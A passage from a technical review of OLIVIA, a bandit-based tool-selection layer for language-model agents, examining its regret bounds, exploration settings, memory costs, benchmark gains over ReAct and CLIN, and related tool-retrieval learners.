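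*Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoff Functions* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2011) avoids the problem with a variant called SupLinUCB, which sorts rounds into groups within which the rewards stay independent. SupLinUCB has a better bound, but only for contexts that don't depend on the learner's earlier choices. The bound also doesn't cover OLIVIA, which runs plain LinUCB.

*Nearly Minimax-Optimal Regret for Linear Contextual Bandits with Arbitrary Adaptive Action Sets* (Jin, 2026) shows how much regret is unavoidable when contexts depend on the history, as a function of the number of options K. With K = d, history-dependence can multiply the regret by $d^{1/4}$, which is about 7 for d = 2,560. Jin's algorithms come close to this limit but are too slow for practical use.

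These results assume that all options share one d-dimensional weight vector and that each option has its own feature vector. The table omits logarithmic factors.

| Result | Can contexts depend on past choices? | Regret grows no faster than |
|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues, SupLinUCB | No | $\sqrt{dT}$ |
| Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, LinUCB with corrected intervals | Yes | $d\sqrt{T}$ |
| Jin, K no larger than d | Yes | $K^{1/4}\sqrt{dT}$ |
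| Jin, K larger than d but polynomial in d | Yes | $d^{3/4}\sqrt{T}$ |

According to *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Regret for Linearly Parameterized Bandits* (2019), earlier work showed that $d\sqrt{T}$ regret is unavoidable when the number of options grows exponentially with $d$. Tool libraries are far smaller than that.

OLIVIA has a separate weight vector for each tool, so it must learn K × d numbers. For a fixed set of K options, Li and colleagues bound the total loss over T calls by $\sqrt{KdT}$. The average loss per call is then about $\sqrt{Kd/T}$, which falls below 0.1 after 100Kd calls. That is 30,000 calls with 50 tools and six features, 12.8 million with 50 tools and 2,560 features, and 768 million with 3,000 tools and 2,560 features. An agent that handles a thousand tasks at six calls each makes only 6,000 calls, too few for these bounds to give a useful guarantee.

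However, the bounds describe the worst case, in which contexts point in every possible direction. The confidence interval that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues derived depends on the determinant of $A_a$, and $A_a$ grows only in the directions of the contexts in which the tool has been tried. Suppose contexts have length 1, rewards are 0 or 1, and the true weights have length at most 1. For a 95% interval, α must be about 2.6 for a tool tried 100 times in the same context, whatever the value of d, and about 5.3 for a tool tried once in each of 100 mutually perpendicular contexts. The first condition for online learning, that similar decisions recur, therefore makes it feasible to learn with thousands of dimensions.

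LinUCB can also be the wrong algorithm when d is large. *Bellman-sufficient Information Complexity* (2026) constructs a problem with as many dimensions as rounds. One version of LinUCB has linear regret on it, while a better method would have much less. An agent with 2,560 dimensions and 6,000 calls isn't far from that ratio of dimensions to rounds, though the problem is artificial.

### Setting the exploration bonus

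The case study in Yu and colleagues' paper uses α = 0.1, far below what these intervals require. A small value makes sense in a large library. Suppose contexts have length 1 and a tool with a starting estimate of 0.5 succeeds every time. With α = 1, it scores 1.46 after its first success, and its score then declines toward 1 as the bonus shrinks. An untried tool with the same starting estimate scores 1.5. The learner would therefore switch from a tool that had just worked to one it had never called, and it would eventually test every tool with a starting estimate above zero. With α = 0.1, the successful tool scores 0.82 and the untried one 0.6, so the learner keeps using the successful tool.

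A small α can also make the agent stop using the best tool. In the two-dimensional example, suppose A succeeds 50% of the time and B 90%. If the first call to each fails, which happens 5% of the time, then with α = 0.1 A scores 0.37 and B 0.32, so the agent goes back to A. If that call succeeds, A's estimate rises to 0.53 and then settles near 0.5. B's score changes only when the agent calls it, so the agent may keep calling A indefinitely and lose an average reward of 0.4 per call. With α = 1, B scores 0.96 after its failure, and the agent tries it again after about five calls to A.

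Ben Yahmed, Abeille and colleagues (2026) proved in *Does LinUCB Need Valid Confidence Sets?* that a fixed α, however small, gives sublinear regret if the options form a smoothly curved shape such as a ball. Small changes in the estimates then shift the chosen option, so the learner ends up exploring every direction. They also showed that on a two-dimensional polygon, any sufficiently small α can lead to linear regret with a probability that doesn't shrink over time. A list of tools is a set of separate points with no curvature, so their guarantee doesn't cover it.

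Developers usually tune α. Li and colleagues warn that the value from their formula may be larger than necessary, and they tuned α on one day of logged traffic with about 4.7 million events. Yu and colleagues report that a moderate α performed best. A newly deployed agent has no log to tune on, so its developer has to guess α or first run a trial with labelled tasks.

### When linear scores are enough

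Yu and colleagues justify the linear model by noting that the language model's own scores are linear in the hidden state. Those scores are logits, which the model turns into probabilities through a nonlinear function. LinUCB needs the expected reward to be linear, and when a tool call earns 0 or 1, its expected reward is a probability. Linear logits don't imply linear probabilities, so whether a linear scorer works is an empirical question. Chu and colleagues also assume that some weight vector predicts the expected rewards exactly, and in 2011 they called the case where none does an open problem.

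In *When Do We Need LLMs?*, Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026) tested the linear approach on choices that involve language by comparing LinUCB and other numerical bandits with methods that call a language model in every round. One group of tests used synthetic movie recommendations with different reward rules. The table gives the cumulative regret, averaged over five runs.

| What determines the reward | LinUCB | Best LLM-based method | Random choice |
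|---|---|---|---|
| Linear rule on numerical data | 36.6 | 54.2 | 256.2 |
| Piecewise rule on numerical data | 181.6 | 150.0 | 297.2 |
| Features extracted from text | 10.2 | 2.6 | 27.6 |
| A language model's score | 43.2 | 35.6 | 130.4 |

LinUCB was the best method where the rule was linear. On the piecewise rule, its regret grew linearly, so it wasn't learning, and random choice was only about 60% worse. On features extracted from text, the only language-model method that beat LinUCB was the one that estimates the rewards of all options in a single prompt. The others had regrets between 11.5 and 17.2. On the last rule, the gap of 7.6 is about as large as the variation between runs.

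A second group of tests is closer to tool choice. In Banking77, a set of customer complaints to a bank, the learner assigns each complaint to one of 77 categories and learns only whether its pick was right. Numerical bandits that take each complaint as an embedding, a vector produced by a separate text model, often matched or beat agents built on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and took much less time per step.

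Berdica and colleagues then varied the number of embedding dimensions. With 2 to 16 dimensions, LinUCB learned quickly but levelled off at low accuracy. With up to 768, it needed more examples but reached higher accuracy. OLIVIA uses the full hidden state, which puts it at the slow end of this trade-off between cold-start length and final accuracy.

They propose two steps for deciding whether a language model should make the choice itself. The developer first asks whether the reward depends on judging meaning that embedding similarity does not capture. If so, a language model is probably necessary. If the answer is unclear, the developer runs LinUCB at several embedding sizes, which takes little compute, and uses it if its accuracy levels off close to the language model's. LinUCB seems suited to matching a request to a link shortener, but not to deciding whether a customer qualifies for a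 refund under a long policy. OLIVIA may have an advantage in cases like the refund decision because the model writes a thought before the scoring layer reads the hidden state, so the context may already contain some of the judgment.

These results may not carry over to OLIVIA. The tests used independent rounds and a small library of 77 categories. The embeddings also came from models that place texts with similar meanings close together, whereas the last layer of an agent's backbone serves to predict the next token. *Multi-Head Latent Control*, by Ghasemabadi, Chen and colleagues (2026), suggests that the last layer may not be the best one to read. They attached small trained predictors to frozen models and chose the layers by experiment. They used the last layer by default to predict whether the model could solve a task, but a middle layer to decide whether to call a tool, ask for information,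 decline or answer directly.

The second predictor improved the F1 score on a benchmark of such decisions by up to 11.7 points. Hidden states contain usable information about tool decisions, sometimes even when the model's action is wrong. But Ghasemabadi and colleagues trained the predictor on labelled examples before deployment, and it decides whether to use a tool, not which one.

### Contexts that depend on earlier choices

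In a bandit problem, a choice affects only the current reward. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) lists tool use among the applications of bandits, and describes bandits as relying on immediate feedback rather than on long chains of changing states. An agent's tool calls do form a chain, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, because each call is added to the history and so changes the hidden state on which the next choice depends.

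The dependence makes confidence intervals harder to derive, but the corrected intervals already account for this. It also changes what regret measures, which no interval can fix. Bandit regret compares each call with the best call available in the context the agent has reached, so it does not count the harm of reaching a bad context. Suppose an agent deletes a customer record by mistake and no later call can complete the task. Every tool then has a reward of 0, so the remaining calls add no regret, and the deletion counts as one wrong call, no worse than a harmless search.

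Regret also undervalues calls that pay off later, like the eligibility check at Mohammadi's support desk.

In OLIVIA's benchmarks the problem is mild, because the reward ignores the order of the calls. Calling one correct tool never prevents the agent from earning the reward for another later, as long as it has calls left. Choosing the tool with the best immediate reward is therefore close to the best overall plan. This would not be true at a real support desk, where checking eligibility after issuing a refund doesn't undo the refund.

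The benchmarks contain a smaller version of the problem. If the agent calls a tool again in the same task after it has been rewarded, the second call usually earns 0. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the hidden state barely moves after B succeeds. B still has the highest score, so the agent calls it again and gets 0, and B's estimate falls from 0.75 to 0.5. The learner has now recorded a success and a failure for the right tool in what looks like the same context. OLIVIA's cap on calls per tool limits the number of these failures, but OLIVIA can avoid the conflict only if the hidden state clearly shows that the link already exists.

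The hidden state may not show this well. In Yu and colleagues' pseudocode, the inputs to each thought are the request and earlier thoughts and actions, but not tool outputs. On task 3, after four wrong calls, the model wrote that it had completed all the required actions.

### The starting scores

OLIVIA starts each tool's weights at the embedding of the tool's name, so the frozen model's knowledge shapes the first choices. An agent that started with random scores would make many bad calls before learning anything. The method has several weaknesses.

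The first is a mismatch with the derivation. The model scores a next token with the vectors of its output layer, but OLIVIA starts from input embeddings. Some models use the same vectors for both, but others, including Mistral-7B, have separate ones. In those models, the product of a hidden state and an input embedding may not reflect the model's own preference. Tool names are also longer than one token. Before the model writes a name, it has a score only for the first token, and "URL Link Shortener.Create a new link" and "URL Link Shortener.Get a list of domains" begin with the same token. Averaging the embeddings over the whole name separates the two functions, but the model doesn't use that average to choose between them.

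Task 3, the failed first attempt at the link request, suggests that the starting scores can be poor. The agent had seen only two tasks, so the scores still mostly reflected the tool names. This is one example, but the layer's choice clearly did not match the need for a short URL that the model had just written down.

The starting scores also carry little weight. Setting $b_a$ to the name's embedding is equivalent to a ridge regression that penalises distance from that embedding instead of from zero. For contexts of length 1 that always point the same way, the prediction after n calls is

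$$\frac{\text{starting score}+\text{number of successes}}{1+n}$$

so the model's preference counts as one observation. That is why one failure halved A's estimate from 0.6 to 0.3. If the starting scores are bad, this is an advantage, because the learner soon overrides them. If they are good, the learner throws away useful knowledge after a couple of noisy rewards. A developer can adjust the balance by starting $A_a$ at λ times the identity and $b_a$ at λ times the embedding, which makes the preference count as λ observations.

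The length of the hidden state used as the context also matters. At length ℓ, each observation weighs ℓ² times as much as the starting score. With ℓ = 10, a single failure reduces a starting score of 0.6 to about 0.006. The bonus for an untried tool becomes αℓ, so at ℓ = 10, α = 0.1 gives the same initial bonus as α = 1 does at length 1. Yu and colleagues describe no rescaling, and raw hidden states are usually much longer than 1, so their α of 0.1 may produce much more exploration than it seems to. Anyone who applies the method to another model should first rescale the hidden states to a fixed length, so that the same α gives the same initial bonus.

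### Memory and access

OLIVIA stores a d × d matrix for each tool, where d is the length of the model's hidden state. For Qwen3-4B, d is 2,560, so each matrix has about 6.6 million entries and takes 26 MB at 32 bits per entry. For Mistral-7B, d is 4,096, so each matrix takes 67 MB.

| Tools | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.3 GB | 3.4 GB |
| 300 | 7.9 GB | 20 GB |
| 3,000 | 79 GB | 201 GB |

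Qwen3-4B takes about 8 GB at 16 bits per weight, so with 300 tools the scoring layer is as large as the model. Yu and colleagues describe the layer as lightweight. Its computation is light, since each update takes a few million operations and no gradients, but it needs a lot of memory when the tool library is large.

Developers can avoid most of this memory use. The matrix for a tool that the agent has never called is still the identity, which needs no storage. For a tool with few calls, the program can store the contexts of those calls instead of the matrix and compute exactly the same bonus from them. A tool with 100 calls then takes about 1 MB on Qwen3-4B instead of 26 MB. This saves memory as long as a tool has many fewer calls than the hidden state has dimensions.

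Compressing the hidden state to 64 numbers saves more memory, since each matrix then takes 16 KB and 3,000 tools fit in 49 MB. The smaller context also shortens the cold start. Experiments by Berdica and colleagues suggest that compression lowers final accuracy, by an amount that would depend on the tools. Li and colleagues accepted a similar trade-off when they compressed each visitor's data to six numbers, partly because storing and retrieving more would have been too demanding for an online service.

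Sharing what the learner knows between tools further reduces the feedback it needs. OLIVIA learns nothing about Bitly's shortener from a successful call to URL Link Shortener. Li and colleagues describe a hybrid version of LinUCB that predicts $z^\top\beta+u^\top\theta_a$, where the weights β are common to all options and z describes the combination of user and option. For an agent, z could record that the request and the tool's description both mention links. A success with one shortener would then raise the score of the other, and the learner would apply some of what it already knows to a new tool.

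None of this helps developers whose hosted models don't return hidden states. The numerical bandits that Berdica and colleagues tested offer a way around this, because their contexts come from a separate embedding model. An agent's program already has the text of the request and the visible record of its actions, so it can embed that text whichever company runs the backbone. The learned weights would then be tied to the embedding model and remain usable after the backbone is retired, though a new backbone may word its thoughts differently enough to shift the contexts. The scoring layer would also lose any information in the hidden state that the model didn't write down.

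## How much the bandit layer gained over static agents

Yu and colleagues tested OLIVIA on four sets of tool-use requests: ToolBench, TaskBench, its variant TaskBench-MM, and the function-calling benchmark BFCL. They scored every agent by F1 against lists of correct tools, and OLIVIA's rewards came from the same lists. The underlying models were Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B, and every method used the same prompt and worked examples.

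For each of three random seeds, the tasks were shuffled and every method ran through them in that order. The experiment compared OLIVIA with three fixed policies (chain-of-thought, BM25 and ReAct) and two methods that learn. One is CLIN, which updates a written memory after each task, and the other is labeled only "Bandit" in the results table. The table shows the average F1.

| Backbone | Method | ToolBench | TaskBench | TaskBench-MM | BFCL |
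|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Chain-of-thought | 0.211 | 0.030 | 0.031 | 0.082 |
| | BM25 | 0.353 | 0.116 | 0.127 | 0.181 |
| | ReAct | 0.520 | 0.174 | 0.162 | 0.272 |
| | Bandit | 0.348 | 0.155 | 0.126 | 0.242 |
| | CLIN | 0.553 | 0.211 | 0.170 | 0.307 |
| | OLIVIA | 0.585 | 0.205 | 0.178 | 0.366 |
| Mistral-7B | Chain-of-thought | 0.142 | 0.036 | 0.064 | 0.107 |
| | BM25 | 0.353 | 0.116 | 0.127 | 0.181 |
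| | ReAct | 0.386 | 0.178 | 0.146 | 0.281 |
| | Bandit | 0.348 | 0.155 | 0.126 | 0.242 |
| | CLIN | 0.394 | 0.193 | 0.127 | 0.324 |
| | OLIVIA | 0.420 | 0.208 | 0.207 | 0.352 |

OLIVIA beat ReAct in all eight comparisons. The gain averaged 0.050 and ranged from 0.016 (TaskBench-MM with Qwen) to 0.094 (BFCL with Qwen). These averages include the early tasks, when the layer had learned almost nothing. In the learning curves, OLIVIA's running average F1 rises over the stream, so its lead on late tasks is probably larger than the table shows.

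On ToolBench, switching from Mistral to Qwen raised ReAct's score by 0.134, about four times the gain from adding OLIVIA's bandit layer to Mistral. On the other three benchmarks, ReAct scored nearly the same with either model, and adding the layer helped more than switching models.

Yu and colleagues say they report standard deviations over the three seeds, but the table has only averages. A seed changes the order of the tasks, so those standard deviations would leave out the uncertainty from testing on a limited number of tasks. As a rough estimate, if the difference in F1 between two methods varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.4, the average difference over 1,000 tasks has a margin of error of about 0.025. Under that assumption, OLIVIA's gains over ReAct on ToolBench and BFCL are real, but its 0.016 gain on TaskBench-MM with Qwen could be noise.

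The consistency of the results is better evidence than any single gain. If the two methods were equally good and the eight comparisons were independent, the probability of OLIVIA winning all eight would be 1 in 256. But the comparisons are not fully independent, because both backbones were tested on the same tasks. Counting each benchmark only once raises the probability to 1 in 16.

### The two other learners

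The plain bandit scored below ReAct in all eight comparisons, so learning from feedback can make an agent perform worse than a fixed policy that uses the language model well. Yu and colleagues don't describe this baseline. Like BM25's, its scores are identical for both backbones to three decimal places, so it evidently uses nothing from the language model. It may ignore the request and learn only which tools tend to earn high rewards. If so, its score of 0.348 on ToolBench is surprisingly high and would mean that a few popular tools make up many of the reference lists.

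OLIVIA beat the plain bandit by 0.050 to 0.237, probably because it takes two things from the model, the hidden state, which describes the situation, and starting scores based on the tool names. The experiment doesn't separate their effects, because the table has no version of OLIVIA that starts from zero. The mismatch between input embeddings and Mistral's separate output layer could have made that model's starting scores worse, but it did no visible harm. OLIVIA's average gain over ReAct was 0.049 with Mistral and 0.052 with Qwen.

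CLIN is the stronger baseline. It beat ReAct in seven of eight comparisons, and OLIVIA beat CLIN in seven of eight, by 0.030 on average. The exception was TaskBench with Qwen, where CLIN scored 0.211 and OLIVIA 0.205. That difference is too small to mean much, but it contradicts the claim in the paper's text that OLIVIA has a higher F1 than CLIN on all four benchmarks. The paper also doesn't specify whether CLIN received the verdict on each call or only feedback on the whole task. If CLIN received less feedback than OLIVIA, part of OLIVIA's lead comes from better feedback, since step-level reward did far better than final reward in the tests on synthetic data.

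### Feedback that the static agents never saw

At six calls per task, OLIVIA would have received about 5,600 right-or-wrong labels before task 935. ReAct, BM25 and chain-of-thought received none and had no way to use them. A developer could have used the same labels to improve the fixed prompt, but no baseline in the table does this.

Some of OLIVIA's advantage may also come from feedback within a single task. When a call earns 0, the layer lowers that tool's score before the next choice, so the agent moves on to another tool. The static agents get no signal that the call was wrong. Erasing everything OLIVIA had learned after each task would show how much of the gain comes from ruling out tools within a task and how much from experience with earlier tasks, but Yu and colleagues didn't test this.

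Stronger fixed policies are also available. Chain-of-thought scored below BM25, a word-matching formula, in all eight comparisons, which suggests that something in the set-up kept the models from using what they know. BM25 is also a weak way to search for tools. *ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023) compared search methods on a collection of 16,464 functions, using a scale where 100 means that the top result was always relevant. BM25 scored 18.5, an off-the-shelf OpenAI embedding model with no training on these tools scored 49.6, and a search model trained on the collection scored 78.0.

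Qin and colleagues also improved on ReAct without any learning across tasks, by letting ChatGPT abandon an unpromising sequence of calls, go back and try another. This raised the share of requests it completed from 35.3% to 63.8%, as judged by another ChatGPT prompt. The search cost more per request, but repeated ReAct runs with the same total cost completed only 44.5%. These percentages aren't comparable with F1, but they show that a static agent can have much more room for improvement than the 0.05 F1 that OLIVIA gained.

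### The step budget limits the score

Every method has the same call budget. In the published examples, the budget is three more than the number of tools on the reference list, and the agent always uses all of it. The paper's main text mentions a stop action, but OLIVIA's pseudocode does not include one.

An agent that can't stop can't get a perfect score. Suppose the list has n tools, the agent makes n + 3 calls, and h of them are correct. Precision is h/(n + 3), recall is h/n, and so

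$$F1=\frac{2h}{2n+3}$$

The highest possible score is the value at h = n.

| Tools on the list | Calls made | Highest possible F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 12 | 0.86 |

For three-tool tasks, OLIVIA's ToolBench score of 0.585 would mean that it found 88% of the correct tools, which is better than the raw score suggests. ReAct's 0.520 would mean 78%. OLIVIA's gain of 0.065 would then be worth about one more correct tool in every three or four tasks. The actual mix of list lengths in the stream would change these figures.

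The paper leaves open whether the ReAct agent could stop early. If it could and OLIVIA couldn't, the comparison would be unfair to OLIVIA, because ReAct could avoid the useless calls that lower precision. If neither could stop, the limit applied to both.

The formula also doesn't account for the order of the calls, so an agent that finds all three tools immediately and then makes three useless calls gets the same 0.67 as one that makes the useless calls first. A user would notice the difference, since useless calls take time and may have side effects.

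### A close reading of the case study

Yu and colleagues illustrate the layer's learning with the link-shortening request, which scored 0 when it appeared as task 3 and 0.67 when it appeared again as task 935. Without the three extra calls, the second attempt would also have scored 0, because its first three calls were all wrong. After more than 900 tasks, the layer still ranked three film and streaming functions above every link tool for this request.

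None of the six wrong functions the agent called at task 3 are among the three wrong ones it called at task 935, as one would expect if the layer had learned from those failures. But all three came from two services it had already tried at task 3. It had called Streaming Availability's "Get Basic" and Watchmode's "Streaming Release Dates" at task 3, and at task 935 it called Streaming Availability's "Search Pro" and Watchmode's "Title Seasons" and "New Titles". OLIVIA has separate weights for each function, so a failure with one Watchmode function can't count against another, whereas a person would have ruled out the whole service after one try.

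Film tools may have kept ranking so high because of how the requests were worded. Task 1130 in the case study is a request for a movie marathon at a company's team-building event, and its correct tools include "Title Seasons" and "Search Pro". If earlier requests were similar, the layer had already rewarded film tools in contexts that mentioned a company and team building, which the link request also mentions. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't show the scores. The starting scores may also have favoured film tools, since the agent already chose them at task 3.

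The first attempt at the link request can't have taught the layer the answer directly, because none of its calls was correct. The link tools must have moved up later, either because they earned rewards in other tasks or because film tools lost points. It is unclear from the case study whether the tasks in between included more copies of the same request, in which case the layer may have memorised the answer, or different link requests, in which case it generalised.

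Repeated requests could account for much of the measured gain. If one task in five were a repeat and OLIVIA scored 0.33 higher than ReAct on each repeat, the average gain would be 0.066 even if OLIVIA learned nothing useful for new requests, which would match its whole gain on ToolBench with Qwen. Yu and colleagues don't report how many requests repeat or score first appearances separately, which would settle the question.

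Task 1130 is meant to show that the layer also handles a request it hasn't seen before. According to the text, the agent chose all three correct tools within its first four steps, but the example printed below it has nine correct tools, and the agent found seven of them in twelve calls. Three of its first four calls were correct. The agent scored 0.67 out of a possible 0.86 and did better than on the link request because only the first of its first seven calls was wrong. But all nine correct tools are film functions, so a learner that had only found film tools to be popular would also do well.

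### Two benchmarks named ToolBench

Yu and colleagues cite *On the Tool Manipulation Capability of Open-source Large Language Models* (2023) as the source of ToolBench. ToolBench's eight tasks include weather queries, cat pictures, house hunting, trip booking and Google Sheets, but none involves films or short links. It has 795 test cases, too few for a stream to reach task 1130 without repeating some.

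The examples almost certainly come from the other ToolBench, which Qin and colleagues built from RapidAPI, a marketplace for online services. The case study uses the name "ToolBench2". To create requests that need several tools, Qin and colleagues sampled two to five related services, took at most three functions from each, and asked ChatGPT to write requests that would use them. The nine correct tools for the film request fit this procedure, with three functions each from Watchmode, OTT details and Streaming Availability.

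The source explains the odd reference lists. The list for the request about action films from the 1990s includes a Watchmode function called "New People", which doesn't help find such films. It is probably there because ChatGPT started from the sampled functions and wrote a request around them.

Qin and colleagues considered it infeasible to fix one correct solution path for each test request, because there are endless valid paths and the services change over time, so they used an automatic judge instead. Their own model completed slightly more requests with five functions found by search than with the listed ones (67.3% against 66.7%). They explain that other functions can often replace the listed ones and sometimes work better. OLIVIA's experiment scores each such replacement as 0.

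Second, similar decisions recur because of how the collection was built. ChatGPT wrote several requests for each sample of functions, so many requests closely resemble others that need the same tools. Exact repeats are harder to explain. The collection has nearly 200,000 requests, so a random draw of a thousand or so would rarely include two copies of the same request unless the collection has many duplicates, the draw came from a small part of it, or the stream ran through some tasks more than once.

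Third, the paper doesn't give the size of the function library. OLIVIA's matrices for all 16,464 functions would take about 430 GB with Qwen3-4B, so the experiment probably used a much smaller set. The same gain would be far more impressive with several thousand functions, most of which would never earn a reward in a thousand tasks, than with a few dozen, each of which could be tried many times.

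Shuffling the stream also makes learning easier, because early and late tasks come from the same mix and the tools behave the same throughout. OLIVIA therefore has recurring decisions, accurate feedback and a stable environment. The experiment shows that the layer can learn modestly under those conditions within a stream of this length.

### How well models already choose tools on BFCL

OLIVIA gained most on BFCL with both backbones, and many other groups have tested models on this benchmark. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) describes its four kinds of single-turn tasks. "Simple" tasks need one call, and "multiple" tasks need one call but offer several candidate tools. "Parallel" tasks need several independent calls to one tool, and "parallel multiple" tasks combine the two difficulties. In multi-turn tasks, the model has to act correctly over a whole conversation.

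The table shows the percent accuracy of two Qwen3 models. The single-turn figures for Qwen3-4B are from *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling* (2026), which used its own prompting method and turned off the model's reasoning mode. The multi-turn figures are from *PROOF-Gen* (2026), which tested an instruction-tuned version of the model on 60 tasks of each kind. The figures for the larger model are from *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026).

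| BFCL task | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| Multiple | 95.5 | 96.0 |
| Parallel | 89.5 | 93.0 |
| Parallel multiple | 88.5 | 91.5 |
| Multi-turn, basic | 30.0 | 63.5 |
| Multi-turn, a needed function is missing | 11.7 | 50.0 |
| Multi-turn, a needed parameter is missing | 24.4 | 38.5 |
| Multi-turn, long context | 28.3 | 33.5 |

The small model that scored 0.272 as a ReAct agent in OLIVIA's experiment thus gets about 95% of the single-call tasks right in the usual test, even though that test is stricter and requires correct arguments as well as the correct tool. Two features of OLIVIA's protocol could explain most of the difference.

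The step budget is one reason the scores are low. If a task needs one call and the agent makes four, it scores only 0.40 even when one of them is the right call. On a stream of only such tasks, ReAct's 0.272 would mean it found the right tool within four calls 68% of the time, and OLIVIA's 0.366 would mean 92%. The real stream may have been a mixture, but the low scores are weak evidence of how well Qwen chooses tools.

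The set of candidate functions may also have differed from the original benchmark's. BFCL gives the model a handful of functions for each task. OLIVIA's pseudocode starts each task with every tool in the library available, and in the link example the agent could choose from at least six film and video services. If the BFCL stream worked the same way, ReAct had to find the right function among all those in the benchmark, which is much harder than the original task. OLIVIA's gain would then be in searching a pooled library, which is reasonable to test but is not what a BFCL score normally measures.

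Larger commercial models do well on single-turn tasks, though not better than Qwen's figures might suggest. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between November 2024 and July 2026, on 309 single-turn tasks sampled from BFCL v4. With ordinary tool calls, accuracy ranged from 66.7% for GPT-5-nano to 86.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a margin of error of four to five points per model. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the table above, because the sample includes tasks from real users, which are harder than the curated ones, and the scorer is different.

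Newer models didn't reliably score higher than older ones in this test. GPT-4o scored 81.9%, and the much newer GPT-5.6-Sol scored 72.2%. GPT-5.6-Sol is unlikely to be worse at choosing tools. The scorer compares argument values as text, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, so it can reject a sensible answer if a value is worded differently. When Patel and colleagues had the models write short Python scripts instead of the usual structured calls, GPT-5.6-Sol rose to 82.8%, while three older OpenAI models fell by 20 to 27 points, mostly because they wrote line breaks incorrectly. This fixed change of format moved scores by ten points or more in both directions, with no learning.

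In a smaller test with 31 tasks, Patel and colleagues put 128 tool descriptions in the prompt, most of them irrelevant, and the accuracy of ordinary tool calls fell by only 2.3 points on average. Current models can therefore mostly choose correctly among a hundred or so well-described tools, and a scoring layer would have few mistakes to correct there.

Multi-turn tasks leave much more room for improvement. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, reported that the best models excel at single-turn calls but still struggle with memory, changing decisions and long tasks. Qwen3-4B fails about three-quarters of the multi-turn tasks. But many of these failures don't come from choosing the wrong tool. When a needed function is missing, the agent should notice this and not call a substitute, and when a parameter is missing, it should ask the user for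 it. OLIVIA's layer always calls some tool, so it can't learn either response. A developer could add "ask the user" and "stop" to the list of actions, each with its own weights, and reward them when they are right. Yu and colleagues didn't test this.

A layer like OLIVIA can help most when the model can't judge tools from their descriptions. BFCL's functions have clear descriptions, and the tool whose description fits the request is usually the right one. In a company's own library, two functions may have nearly identical descriptions while one returns stale data, and the model can't tell which one by reading the descriptions.

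## Learning what tool descriptions leave out

A tool's description may be vague, or out of date because the provider changed the interface without notice. Even an accurate description doesn't show how busy the service is today, or which of several suitable tools a particular user prefers. Researchers have built learners for all of these gaps without fine-tuning the language model. Their experiments show how often a fixed method would have worked just as well.

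### Vague or misleading descriptions

Agents with large tool libraries often find tools by embedding search. A text model turns the request into a vector $q$ and each tool's description into a vector $\theta_i$, and the program ranks the tools by the inner product $q^\top\theta_i$. If a tool's description is poor, its vector may not match the requests it should serve, so the search keeps missing it on similar requests. Pan and colleagues' Online-Optimized RAG adjusts the tool vectors in response to feedback, without changing the backbone or the embedding model.

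The method chooses tool i with a probability given by the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(q^\top\theta_i)}{\sum_j\exp(q^\top\theta_j)}$$

After the call, the learner finds out only whether the chosen tool was right. It then updates the vector of every tool in the library:

$$\theta_i\leftarrow\theta_i-\eta\left(p_i-\frac{\mathbf{1}[\,i\text{ was called and was right}\,]}{p_i}\right)q$$

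Here η is the learning rate, a small constant such as 0.00001. Suppose the link shortener has a probability of 0.2 for the team-building request. If the agent calls it and the call is right, the bracket equals 0.2 − 1/0.2 = −4.8, and the shortener's vector moves toward the request by 4.8η. If the call is wrong, or the agent calls another tool, the bracket is 0.2 and the vector moves away by 0.2η.

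Dividing by $p_i$ compensates for how rarely the agent tries the tool. If the feedback identified the shortener as the right tool, a gradient step on the usual classification loss, $-\log p_i$, would move the shortener's vector toward the request by 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 units. Without that information, the learner moves the vector by +4.8 units in the 20% of cases where the agent calls the shortener and by −0.2 units in the other 80%, which averages 0.96 − 0.16 = 0.8. A wrong tool's vector always moves away by $p_i$ units, as it would with full information. The update is therefore an unbiased estimate of the gradient, even though the feedback may never identify the right tool.

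An unbiased estimate can still be very noisy. If the learner picks the right tool with probability 0.002, that tool's vector moves slightly away from the request about 499 times out of 500 and jumps back by about 500 units on the remaining one. Pan and colleagues define regret as the learner's total loss minus the loss of the best fixed set of tool vectors, chosen in hindsight. Their upper bound on regret is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{p}$, where p is the lowest probability the learner gives to a right tool. The bound is nearly ten times as large at p = 0.002 as at p = 0.2.

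Probabilities this low are normal under the formula as written. OpenAI's embeddings have length 1, so every inner product lies between −1 and 1. In a library of 1,000 tools, if the right tool scores 0.8 and every other tool scores 0.2, the softmax gives the right one a probability of 0.0018. An agent that picked tools this way would call the right one about once in 550 requests, so Pan and colleagues' claim that their method explores without sacrificing the current user's experience can't be true in a library like this one. Multiplying the inner products by 20 would raise the probability to 0.99, and the update would remain unbiased.

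The published scores don't reveal this problem because they measure how well the updated vectors rank the tools, regardless of which tool the agent samples. The table shows recall at 10, the percentage of correct tools that appear in the first ten results, on four tool collections. The reranker is a model that reads the request and a tool's description together and scores the match.

| Method | UltraTool | ToolRet-Web | ToolRet-Code | ToolRet-Customized |
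|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 32.1 | 17.8 | 34.5 | 49.2 |
| OpenAI embeddings, fixed | 83.6 | 32.4 | 53.5 | 63.8 |
| OpenAI embeddings, each request seen once | 85.4 | 34.6 | 54.3 | 65.6 |
| OpenAI embeddings, requests seen repeatedly | 86.8 | 37.8 | 58.5 | 69.4 |
| Best reranker, no feedback | 84.5 | 48.5 | 60.8 | 64.6 |

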